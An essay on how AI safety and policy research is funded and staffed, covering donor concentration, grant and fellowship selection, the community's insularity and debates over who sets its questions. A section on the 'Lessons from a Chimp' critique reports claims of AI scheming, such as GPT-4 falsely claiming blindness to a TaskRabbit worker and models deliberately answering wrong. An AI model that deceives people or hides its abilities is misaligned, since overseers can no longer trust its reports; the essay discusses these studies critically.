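Private donors pay for much of the AI safety and policy research done outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $352 million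 in August 2026 alone and said it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

These totals are far above the $205 million that Transformer counted from January 2024 to late 2025. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, counted grants for "navigating transformative AI", so the figures may cover different categories. Coefficient gives no separate total for policy research.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders. Many of its figures are estimates from public information, and some money appears twice because funders also give to each other.

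| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
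| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | 1 |

Coefficient gave nearly three quarters of the 2025 total and is expected to give a little over half of the 2026 total. The top three funders account for about 90% of the money expected in 2026. Some funders also share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Moskovitz both helped start Lightcone Commons. An applicant rejected by one funder therefore has fewer independent funders left to try than the table suggests.

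AI companies give much less money directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's size at just over $10 million and says the latest projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people who study the safety of openly released models, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). These credits cover computing but not living costs, so they are little use to an unpaid policy writer.

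The wealth that AI companies create matters much more. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged to charity 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Much of this will presumably go to other causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

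Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on those companies' share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI too. He asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One gave him Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Researchers who recommend rules that would cut AI companies' profits may therefore be recommending a cut in their own future funding. This need not change anyone's conclusions, but it is a conflict of interest that readers should know about.

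Governments take part mostly by hiring researchers. A count of the field in September 2025 found about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the equivalent American centre. The British institute also launched a £15 million grant programme for technical alignment research in 2025. According to Transformer, American federal funding agencies have shown little interest in such research.

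### Why strangers cost more to judge

Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time rather than money, and it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones". It has sped up by simplifying approval, so a typical grant needs the consent of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to set up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. It did not need to assess his ability because he has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

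Unknown applicants have no such shortcut, and may not even be evaluated. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its open call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026. In a notice copied by Granted AI, Coefficient said its staff would spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. In September it opened another call, *Project Tailwind* (2026), for people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects.

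Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that recruiting someone he already knew was "so much easier". An applicant he didn't know was "literally a random person from the internet", whom he had to check first. An employer already knows whether an acquaintance finishes projects, admits mistakes and gets on with colleagues. To learn the same about a stranger, the employer has to read their work, call referees and perhaps set a test.

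Suppose a funder needs one hour to judge a person it knows and ten hours to judge a stranger equally well. Suppose 30% of the people it knows deserve a grant, compared with 10% of strangers. Finding one good grantee then takes a little over three hours among people it knows and 100 hours among strangers, so a busy funder will start with people it knows. But if it knows 50 people and 1,000 strangers want to apply, 15 of the people it knows and 100 of the strangers deserve a grant, so a funder that considers only people it knows will miss most of the good candidates.

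FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, said on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the staff to evaluate applications. Its $12 million for grants came from Open Philanthropy. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had overlooked could therefore get some of its money through FAR.AI, but only if such an expert knew and nominated them.

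Small grants are also expensive to give relative to their size, because checking an applicant takes time whatever the amount. Twenty hours of work at $100 an hour costs $2,000, which is 8% of a $25,000 grant but only 0.02% of a $10 million one. To give away $1 billion in a year, Coefficient's 70 AI staff have to average about $14 million each, or some 570 grants of $25,000. The grants it listed publicly for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's averaged about $26,000. An outsider who needs six months' living costs is asking for too little to interest the funders who hold most of the field's money.

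### Small grants and regranting

For nine years, the Long-Term Future Fund made grants of the size an outsider usually needs. By August 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. In 2020, it funded 34 of 211 applications, or 16%. In the year to March 2023, it funded 263 of 878, or 30%, as its former chair reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. The fund gave away $9.1 million in the later period, seven times as much as in 2020. The applications may also have improved, but one that failed in 2020 might have succeeded two years later just because there was more money.

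The fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the managers explain that they wanted to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. The Transformative AI Fund, run by a new team, funds much of the same work. It is starting with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000, and the team hopes to raise much more. Anyone can apply at any time, and most grants should be below $150,000. The team plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

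The new fund expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to ask for. A funder misses these projects if it first decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. The fund also expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few big successes to make up for the rest. This approach makes sense when a failure loses only the grant money, as is usually the case when someone spends six months on a mediocre report. It makes less sense for public campaigns, where a failure can also damage other people's work.

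*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes another attempt to reach people outside the usual circles. The project's founders say most opportunities are hidden in "insider networks", private emails and chat channels. They are building a public database of people and projects that need money, and planned a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. They promised decisions within weeks and said they would publish every application and review.

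Other donors use regranting, in which they give chosen people a budget to grant as they see fit. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in all. Some were small, such as $502 for someone in China to attend a conference and $600 for a researcher to present a poster in Tokyo. Others supported policy work, including $12,000 for an AI governance exchange focused on China and $5,000 from each of three regrantors for the AI 2027 team.

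An applicant to Manifund needs approval from only one of its 22 regrantors, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, so both good and bad projects are more likely to be funded. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Manifund can make grants within days. Regrantors also publish their reasons for approving grants.

Those reasons show how much regrantors still depend on people they know. Between April 2025 and June 2026, they gave away about $2 million, more than half of it to eight projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, who contributed $200,000 of that, wrote, "I asked Forethought to apply." Another regrantor gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney and described his opinion of it as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Both projects may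 deserve the money, and asking well-informed colleagues is a sensible way to check. But someone unknown to the regrantors and their colleagues still has to get their attention first.

Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate on their advice. Evaluators can recommend any organisation in the world, even one that hasn't applied, so an outsider has a chance if just one of them admires it. Lightcone Commons' founders concede that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad. When quality is this hard to judge, evaluators have more reason to rely on reputation, which favours insiders.

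Some of the new money is specifically for policy. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals, due by October 2026, on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It had about $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour, and applicants should hear back within four weeks. A short form makes it easier for outsiders to apply, but the foundation still has to find out who they are.

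### Criticising the people who pay

When a few donors fund most of a field, researchers may avoid criticising them or their ideas. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper about the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian approach". They wanted more varied and democratic research.

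In a forum post, Cremer described writing the paper with a co-author as the most emotionally draining work they had done. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and the two sought out about half of them expecting them to be sceptical. The published version was the 28th. Many reviewers were fair and improved the argument. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors. These reviewers told the two privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

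Cremer wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." The post gives no example of a donor punishing a critic, and the senior scholars may have misjudged the donors. But the fear could still do harm, because researchers who expect a donor to object may drop a paper without asking, and the donor may never find out. Some people privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for a paper they wouldn't have dared to write themselves. Azoulay and colleagues suspected a similar reluctance among outsiders in the life sciences.

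William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, replied that he was sorry they had been through this. He said he was excited to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas or the practical conclusions people drew from them. He asked anyone who wanted money for such work to contact him, and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. The offer suggests that at least one influential person in the movement welcomed criticism, but a critic who accepted it would still have depended on MacAskill's goodwill.

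In 2022, effective altruists held a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their own ideas and work. The prizes paid critics for finished work but did not protect their next grants. Cremer had also asked for more independent sources of money and for open funding decisions. A large new source, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 but closed that November when the FTX exchange collapsed. By 2026, Coefficient's share of the total had fallen, and several small funders had begun to publish the reasons for their funding decisions or promised to do so. However, the biggest new funder in the table is the OpenAI Foundation, which may be a better source of money for people who disagree with effective altruism than for people who want to regulate OpenAI.

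Nobody appears to have tested whether critics lose funding. A test would need to compare critics' applications with equally good ones from non-critics, and only the funders have the records.

Donors also influence which kinds of work people do. In 2025, someone from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, counted about 203 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 full-time advocates, who try to persuade politicians and the public. Most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the group, so it had an interest in showing that they neglected advocacy. The count also relied on quick judgements from job titles. But if it is roughly right, an outsider who wants to lobby for an AI law will find far fewer paid jobs than one who wants to write about it.

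### How fellowships choose

Competition for fellowship places has become intense. Transformer reports that MATS, which pairs people at the start of their careers with experienced AI safety researchers, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. Its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, which is about 4%.

MATS trains mainly technical researchers, so its admission rate may not apply to policy programmes, whose rates are harder to find. GovAI, one of the best-known policy programmes, describes how it chooses. Opportunity Desk (2026), which advertises openings, lists four stages for GovAI's 2026 summer fellowship. Applicants sent in written answers, and those who passed took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. The best then did a paid work test from home, and the finalists had an interview. GovAI looked for qualities including intellectual honesty,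 openness to feedback and comfort expressing uncertainty.

Choosing people by a paid work test is fairer to outsiders than asking for nominations, because the test shows what applicants can do regardless of whom they know. Paying applicants to take it also helps those who can't afford to work for free. But a short test can't show whether someone will finish a long project, so selectors may still look at applicants' past work.

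Many successful applicants already have considerable experience. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduces its latest fellows in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. One senior fellow had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, built neural networks at a NASA research centre and just finished a GovAI fellowship. Another fellow was a law student who already wrote for *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. Two people can't represent everyone admitted, but the former diplomat's route suggests how one fellowship can lead to the next.

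In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) argues that the advantage extends to jobs outside research. Clay finished a selective programme for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. Clay argues that most programmes choose people for their research skills and that their graduates find it easier to convince employers that they share the field's goals, so an excellent organiser or campaigner may lose a job to a former research fellow who is worse at it. In a survey of 25 leaders that Clay cites, leadership, policy expertise and media work all ranked as more neglected than research.

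GovAI now offers a separate programme for some of these people. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* welcomes applicants with experience in communications, advocacy, management or fundraising, and says that operations staff and managers are among the people most in demand. Flynn described much the same shortage in 2017. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to newcomers and to experienced professionals from neighbouring fields who want to work on American AI policy.

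Fellowships also influence what newcomers study. After several months of mostly unsuccessful applications, Pranjal Garg collected the projects offered by MATS and three other programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg describes each project as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. Applicants whose ideas don't fit any mentor's project may have to set those ideas aside to get a fellowship.

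Successful fellows then compete for a limited number of jobs. The September 2025 count estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff had doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy had grown from 100 to 500. Over roughly the same period, applications to MATS rose twentyfold. Some of that rise may come from people applying to many programmes at once, but it is far too large for the number of jobs to have kept up.

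The count has weaknesses. Its author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated many staff numbers from their websites. Readers pointed out that it missed academics and Chinese groups. A member of one Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on advanced AI. Because the count covers the staff of organisations, it also leaves out nearly all outsiders, whose number is unknown.

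Coefficient nevertheless says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Both claims can be true if the field still has many beginners and few experienced people, as Brundage described in 2024. The Transformative AI Fund's founders think organisations, and people able to found them, are scarcer than trained researchers. If they are right, more fellowships would produce more candidates for the same jobs unless somebody also created new organisations to hire them.

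### Repeating work that nobody can see

People who miss out on jobs and fellowships often hear that they should start a useful project anyway and use the results to show what they can do. Anaeli V. (2026), in *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, describes trying this in the final months of a contract job. Anaeli V., who had a background in policy and international relations, read the project lists of two fellowship programmes and wrote to researchers whose work seemed related. The researchers were friendly and willing to help.

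Anaeli V. picked a question about AI and biosecurity from a published list, scoped the project and studied the existing regulations, talking to experts throughout. Someone at an established organisation turned out to be already working on an almost identical topic. That work was not public, and none of the experts Anaeli V. had consulted knew about it. They knew their own projects but had no overview of the field.

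Aaron Scher, who was then reading applications for AI governance research jobs, replied that this was less of a loss than it seemed, because several teams working separately on one question often produce better results by bringing different ideas and emphases. Scher wouldn't hold it against an applicant that a similar paper had come out at the same time, as long as the applicant had copied nothing and added something new. Scher also thought that organisations coordinate less in most academic fields than in AI governance.

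Scher's argument is strongest for finished work. Readers can compare two completed papers and have more reason to trust a conclusion that both reached independently. But Anaeli V. had done only the preparation and saw no way to make the rest distinct enough to be worth finishing, so nobody gained a second opinion. Duplication also costs independent researchers more, because those living on savings, unlike salaried researchers, aren't paid for the weeks they spent on a project they have to abandon.

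Anaeli V. then asked how to get early feedback on an idea, since fellowships often require previous work before offering the supervision people need to produce it. Scher tries to judge all work by its quality, regardless of its source, and regards an excellent single-author paper as an especially strong sign. But when junior people ask for comments, their ideas are usually too vague to assess, and most have spent less than half an hour on them. Scher suggested first spending a couple of hours reading the literature and writing a detailed plan.

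That is reasonable advice for getting a reply from a busy expert, but Anaeli V. had already done much more, and the experts still couldn't warn of a project they hadn't heard of. Anaeli V. proposed that fellowships put promising rejected applicants in touch with each other, and that anyone who takes a question from a public list add a dated note saying so. The notes would help only if salaried researchers also used them, since their work was what others couldn't see. Scher also suggested starting with much shorter projects, such as research sprints, so that newcomers who turn out to be repeating someone else's work lose less time.

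## What is lost when a small community sets the questions?

Fellows usually work on questions their mentors chose, and donors decide which mentors can afford to take fellows. In AI safety, many of the mentors, donors and well-known writers know each other. Together they influence what the field studies, even if nobody planned it.

Critics argue that people who are close to each other may share mistakes that none of them notices. They also argue that people whom AI will affect may deserve a say in which of its problems get attention. These objections are separate, since a small community could be correct about everything and still lack the legitimacy to decide alone, and a perfectly representative panel could still be wrong.

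### How the community keeps going

Political scientists use the neutral term "epistemic community" for a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge, and whose claims influence policy. One well-known example is the atmospheric scientists who helped persuade governments in the 1980s to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone.

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors applied the term to AI safety in the journal *First Monday*. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, names the others as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the distant future and threats to human survival had merged into a single community. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of a philosophy podcast, Ahmed says that the team began with the FTX Future Fund and the career advice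 of 80,000 Hours. It then examined four practices:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in. A typical student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company.
- Forecasts put dates and probabilities on a danger that has never occurred, which makes it easier to discuss and more urgent.
- Researchers post papers on forums without waiting for peer review, and others quickly build on them.
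- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the sponsors have set.

Ahmed and co-authors concluded that these practices reinforce each other. Recruits write papers and forecasts, which attract more recruits and money. Members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which helped the community keep its influence after FTX collapsed. The researchers think readers need to understand the community's culture to judge its factual claims, because those claims are so closely connected to members' moral convictions.

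This qualitative study examines how beliefs spread and does not test whether they are true. Climate scientists also recruit students, make forecasts and build on each other's papers. The study deliberately and largely excludes parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields.

Ahmed also criticises the people in the study. On the podcast, Ahmed called the public release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt" and wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed. More than two years later, AI has advanced faster than most sceptics expected. This makes "hype" a poor explanation of the community's forecasts, though it does not prove that AI threatens human survival. Ahmed also described most interviewees as "very earnest" and did not want to discard everything they were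 working on.

When someone posted a link to the study on LessWrong, one reader from the community replied that the introduction was hard to get through and that they couldn't identify its main point. The study disputes few specific claims, so its subjects had little to rebut.

### Who is missing

The best figures are for women, and even these are a couple of years old. In a survey of AI safety researchers from about 2024, men outnumbered women nine to one. The training programme MATS published its own ratios in response. For comparison, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) puts women at 22% of people in AI and machine learning. WomenTech Network also compiles figures for AI professionals on LinkedIn and technical staff at large machine-learning companies.

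| Group | Share who are women |
|---|---|
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 8% |
| AI safety survey respondents, about 2024 | 10% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 18% |
| MATS participants, winter 2023–24 | 20% |
| Technical staff at major machine-learning companies | 20% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 28% |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn worldwide, 2024 | 31% |

The shortage of women in AI generally does not fully explain the shortage in AI safety. The shortage in AI safety was worst among mentors, who have the most influence over what newcomers study. The mix of applicants was changing quickly, but it can take years for an applicant to become a mentor.

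Ahmed told Overthink that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Donors' priorities may help explain this. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on donors who try to prevent AI catastrophes, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. Since then, the number of policy and advocacy staff has grown faster than the number of technical staff.

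One loss is good information about other countries. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where members often work, live and socialise together. The September 2025 count of AI safety staff missed Chinese groups, so it can't be used to judge how international the field is.

A group of men from California can study a problem that mainly affects women in Kenya, so none of these figures proves that the field has neglected an important question. But the group may be slower to notice such a problem. Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, and a UN report finding that AI is over three times more likely to disrupt women's jobs than men's.

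### Shared errors

A community can appear to reach a consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of AI researchers think AI is very dangerous, and they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to go into AI safety. About 71% of AI safety researchers will then think AI is very dangerous. Their agreement mostly reflects who joined the field, so it is not independent evidence that they are right.

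In a survey from February 2026, the organisers of a private summit for leaders in existential risk asked attendees how likely humanity was to die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%. One critic called this an "echo" effect, saying that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by central members of the group and polled them, then reported the results as what leaders in the field believed. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

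Someone involved in the survey replied to the charge of steering that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The results also showed wide disagreement, with estimates from 5% to 95%. These are fair answers, but they don't remove the selection, which the report on the survey acknowledged.

We also cannot tell which group is right from how its members were selected. Half of the attendees' median dates for AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, half of the answers to a similar question fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. The questions and survey dates differed, but AI has since progressed more as the attendees would have predicted.

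People near the centre of the community also worry about its insularity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. According to Transformer, one of the experts' main complaints was that the community was too insular. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post about the same interviews, pointed out that the vast majority of the 17 seemed to work for AI companies, Open Philanthropy, or its allies and grantees.

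A tight network can also lead too many people to work on one approach. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study how computers process language complained that newcomers to the subject were reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with academic conferences. Google DeepMind later scaled back some of its own interpretability work. The method may still prove valuable, but a field with more varied advisers might have pursued a wider range of approaches.

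### Apes and scheming AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for shared error. Its twelve authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on whether AI systems scheme ("covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals") with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many researchers took this as evidence that apes could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared their excitement and trained a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no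 grammar. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funders abandoned the research.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming. The claim that AI systems scheme is exciting, and people readily attribute intentions to anything that behaves like a person. Most of the papers also come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had been formally peer reviewed.

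Critics raise four objections, including that researchers rely on anecdotes and that many experiments lack proper controls. In one anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In one experiment, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers had told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

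The third criticism is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They often write a sinister story that gives a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and treat its wavering as a warning sign. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver just as much without alarming anyone. Finally, the papers use words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that the model has beliefs and desires.

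A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires controls, but argued that a single failure is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher rejected the complaint about language, arguing that papers without the disputed words would be much harder for lay readers and hardly any better as science. The researcher also argued that if a model is like an actor, as Summerfield and colleagues suggest, the beliefs and aims of the character it usually plays still matter to the people who deal with that character. Another reader added that deception means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver does not, so nobody can define it without mentioning beliefs.

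The critique shows that some experiments were weaker than their titles implied, but not that friendship among the authors was the cause. Haste could have produced the same faults, and Summerfield and colleagues concede that fast-moving technology sometimes justifies publishing early. Their criticisms also do not necessarily apply to experiments published since July 2025. They praise the field for releasing data and code, which lets other people reanalyse the evidence, as Terrace did. Terrace was an insider who had hoped for the opposite result, and a complete record that anyone could analyse changed researchers' minds.

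### Whose problems count

Better experiments would not answer the complaint about legitimacy. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) appeared in *Science* in July 2023, shortly before Britain held the first international AI safety summit. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They wrote that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit the dangers.

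A sociotechnical approach considers the risks of an AI system within the social systems around it, as Lazar's research group explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Suppose a government uses AI to assess claims for disability benefits. An engineer might test whether the system follows its instructions. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask who wrote the instructions, whether claimants can appeal, and whether the agency should use AI for these decisions at all. Claimants know things about these questions that an engineer does not. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society reports that, at a workshop Lazar helped organise, community advocacy groups were described as a notable omission from much AI safety work, though their exact role remained an open question.

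"Only" may be too strong, however, because consulting claimants will not reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Some people also fear that a wider definition of safety would draw attention away from the most serious danger. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it absurd to confuse threats to civilisation with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures.

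In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wide definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They think people should judge each project on its merits instead of ruling some out by definition. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who ranks the projects when money is short.

The public might rank the community's founding concern, existential risk, last. A Transformer article reports a 2025 poll in which every demographic group put it at the bottom of their worries about AI. The article argues that the movement shut out the public by design. It lists people AI has already harmed, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images and workers in Nairobi who screen traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. These people are among the least represented in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and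 trains video-makers to explain AI risks, asked how anyone could claim to find a solution for people whose experience they didn't know.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer, worries that a popular movement would take up causes such as banning data centres and drop existential risk. He thinks the community's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could destroy both. Alexander McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up, so a community that stays away from politics will be ignored.

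The dispute is easier to resolve if research and government are considered separately. Donors may pay for research on an unpopular question, or on a rare disease, without anyone else's agreement, and the research may later prove important. But legislators' time and public money belong to everyone, so experts who ask for a law have to persuade people who never chose their questions. An existential catastrophe would also affect children and people not yet born, who can't vote or answer polls. That is a reason for someone to speak up for them, but it doesn't give any particular group the right to do so unchallenged.

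### Who deserves a hearing

The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism as well as on how carefully its members think. People who share an assumption may be unable to see it, so they need critics who do not share it. This offers a way to judge whether a community is too closed. Longino's argument differs from the diversity theorems, which concern people who already agree on what a good answer is.

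Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism:

- Critics need recognised public places to publish.
- The community has to respond, and over time change its beliefs when the criticism is good.
- Critics and defenders need some public standards that both can appeal to.
- Members have to weigh arguments on their merits, whatever the speaker's wealth or rank. Longino calls this "tempered" equality, because people do differ in knowledge and skill.

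AI safety does fairly well on the first condition, since its forums publish a lot of criticism. Its record on responding to that criticism is mixed. The AI 2027 forecasters paid their critics and corrected the model, but some senior scholars tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper. Shared standards are often missing, so a forecast based on expert judgement may persuade a regular LessWrong reader but seem speculative to a sociologist. Equality suffers most in private documents and invitation-only meetings, because outsiders with good arguments can't take part.

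These conditions also require critics to answer replies and drop objections that others have refuted. A company that repeats a discredited argument to delay regulation has no grounds to complain of exclusion when people stop listening.

In their 2002 paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked where the right to take part should end. They accepted that scientists have often wrongly ignored people without credentials. For example, after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in northern England, and government scientists tested a remedy on fenced-in sheep. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in pens, which would spoil the experiment, but the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the trials.

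Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers deserved a hearing on sheep because they were experts on sheep, and that being members of the public gave them no special authority on radioactive caesium. They think people with relevant expertise, certified or not, should decide technical questions, while everyone should have a say in political ones. The two sociologists also distinguish the ability to do technical work from the ability to discuss it competently with those who do. Collins, who had spent decades among physicists studying gravitational waves, later answered a set of questions about the subject. Nine physicists compared his answers with a real expert's, and none could identify which were the sociologist's.

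By this test, the policy graduate may be an expert on how a licensing law would work, even without an affiliation, but would have to learn a lot before judging experiments on scheming. A content moderator in Nairobi is an expert on how moderation fails. The two have an equal vote on how much risk a country should accept.

Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans took the questions for granted. Before experts can answer a technical question, someone has to decide that it is worth asking, and that choice is partly political. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to deceive its testers, but technical expertise alone can't settle whether a safety institute should spend its budget on that question or on fraud against pensioners. Wynne's objection supports Lazar and Nelson's case for giving more people a say in the agenda, but it does not imply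 that a vote should decide the result of an experiment.

### The case for a small community

When AI safety research began, few universities would have chosen its questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. David Krueger told Transformer that most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI at Harvard, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. If the founders had needed approval from a representative panel of computer scientists, they probably would not have got it. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

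People who agree on the basics can also spend their time on details. When one alignment researcher tells another that a model may be "sandbagging", neither has to explain that this means hiding its abilities, or argue that it matters. A newcomer who disputes the premise may be right, but a group that debated it at every meeting would have little time for experiments. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that shared assumptions may similarly help researchers in young life science fields build on each other's work.

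Trust has practical uses beyond the candour that people value in private documents. According to Transformer, close ties allow the level of collaboration the field needs. They also save time, which matters more to people who expect transformative AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

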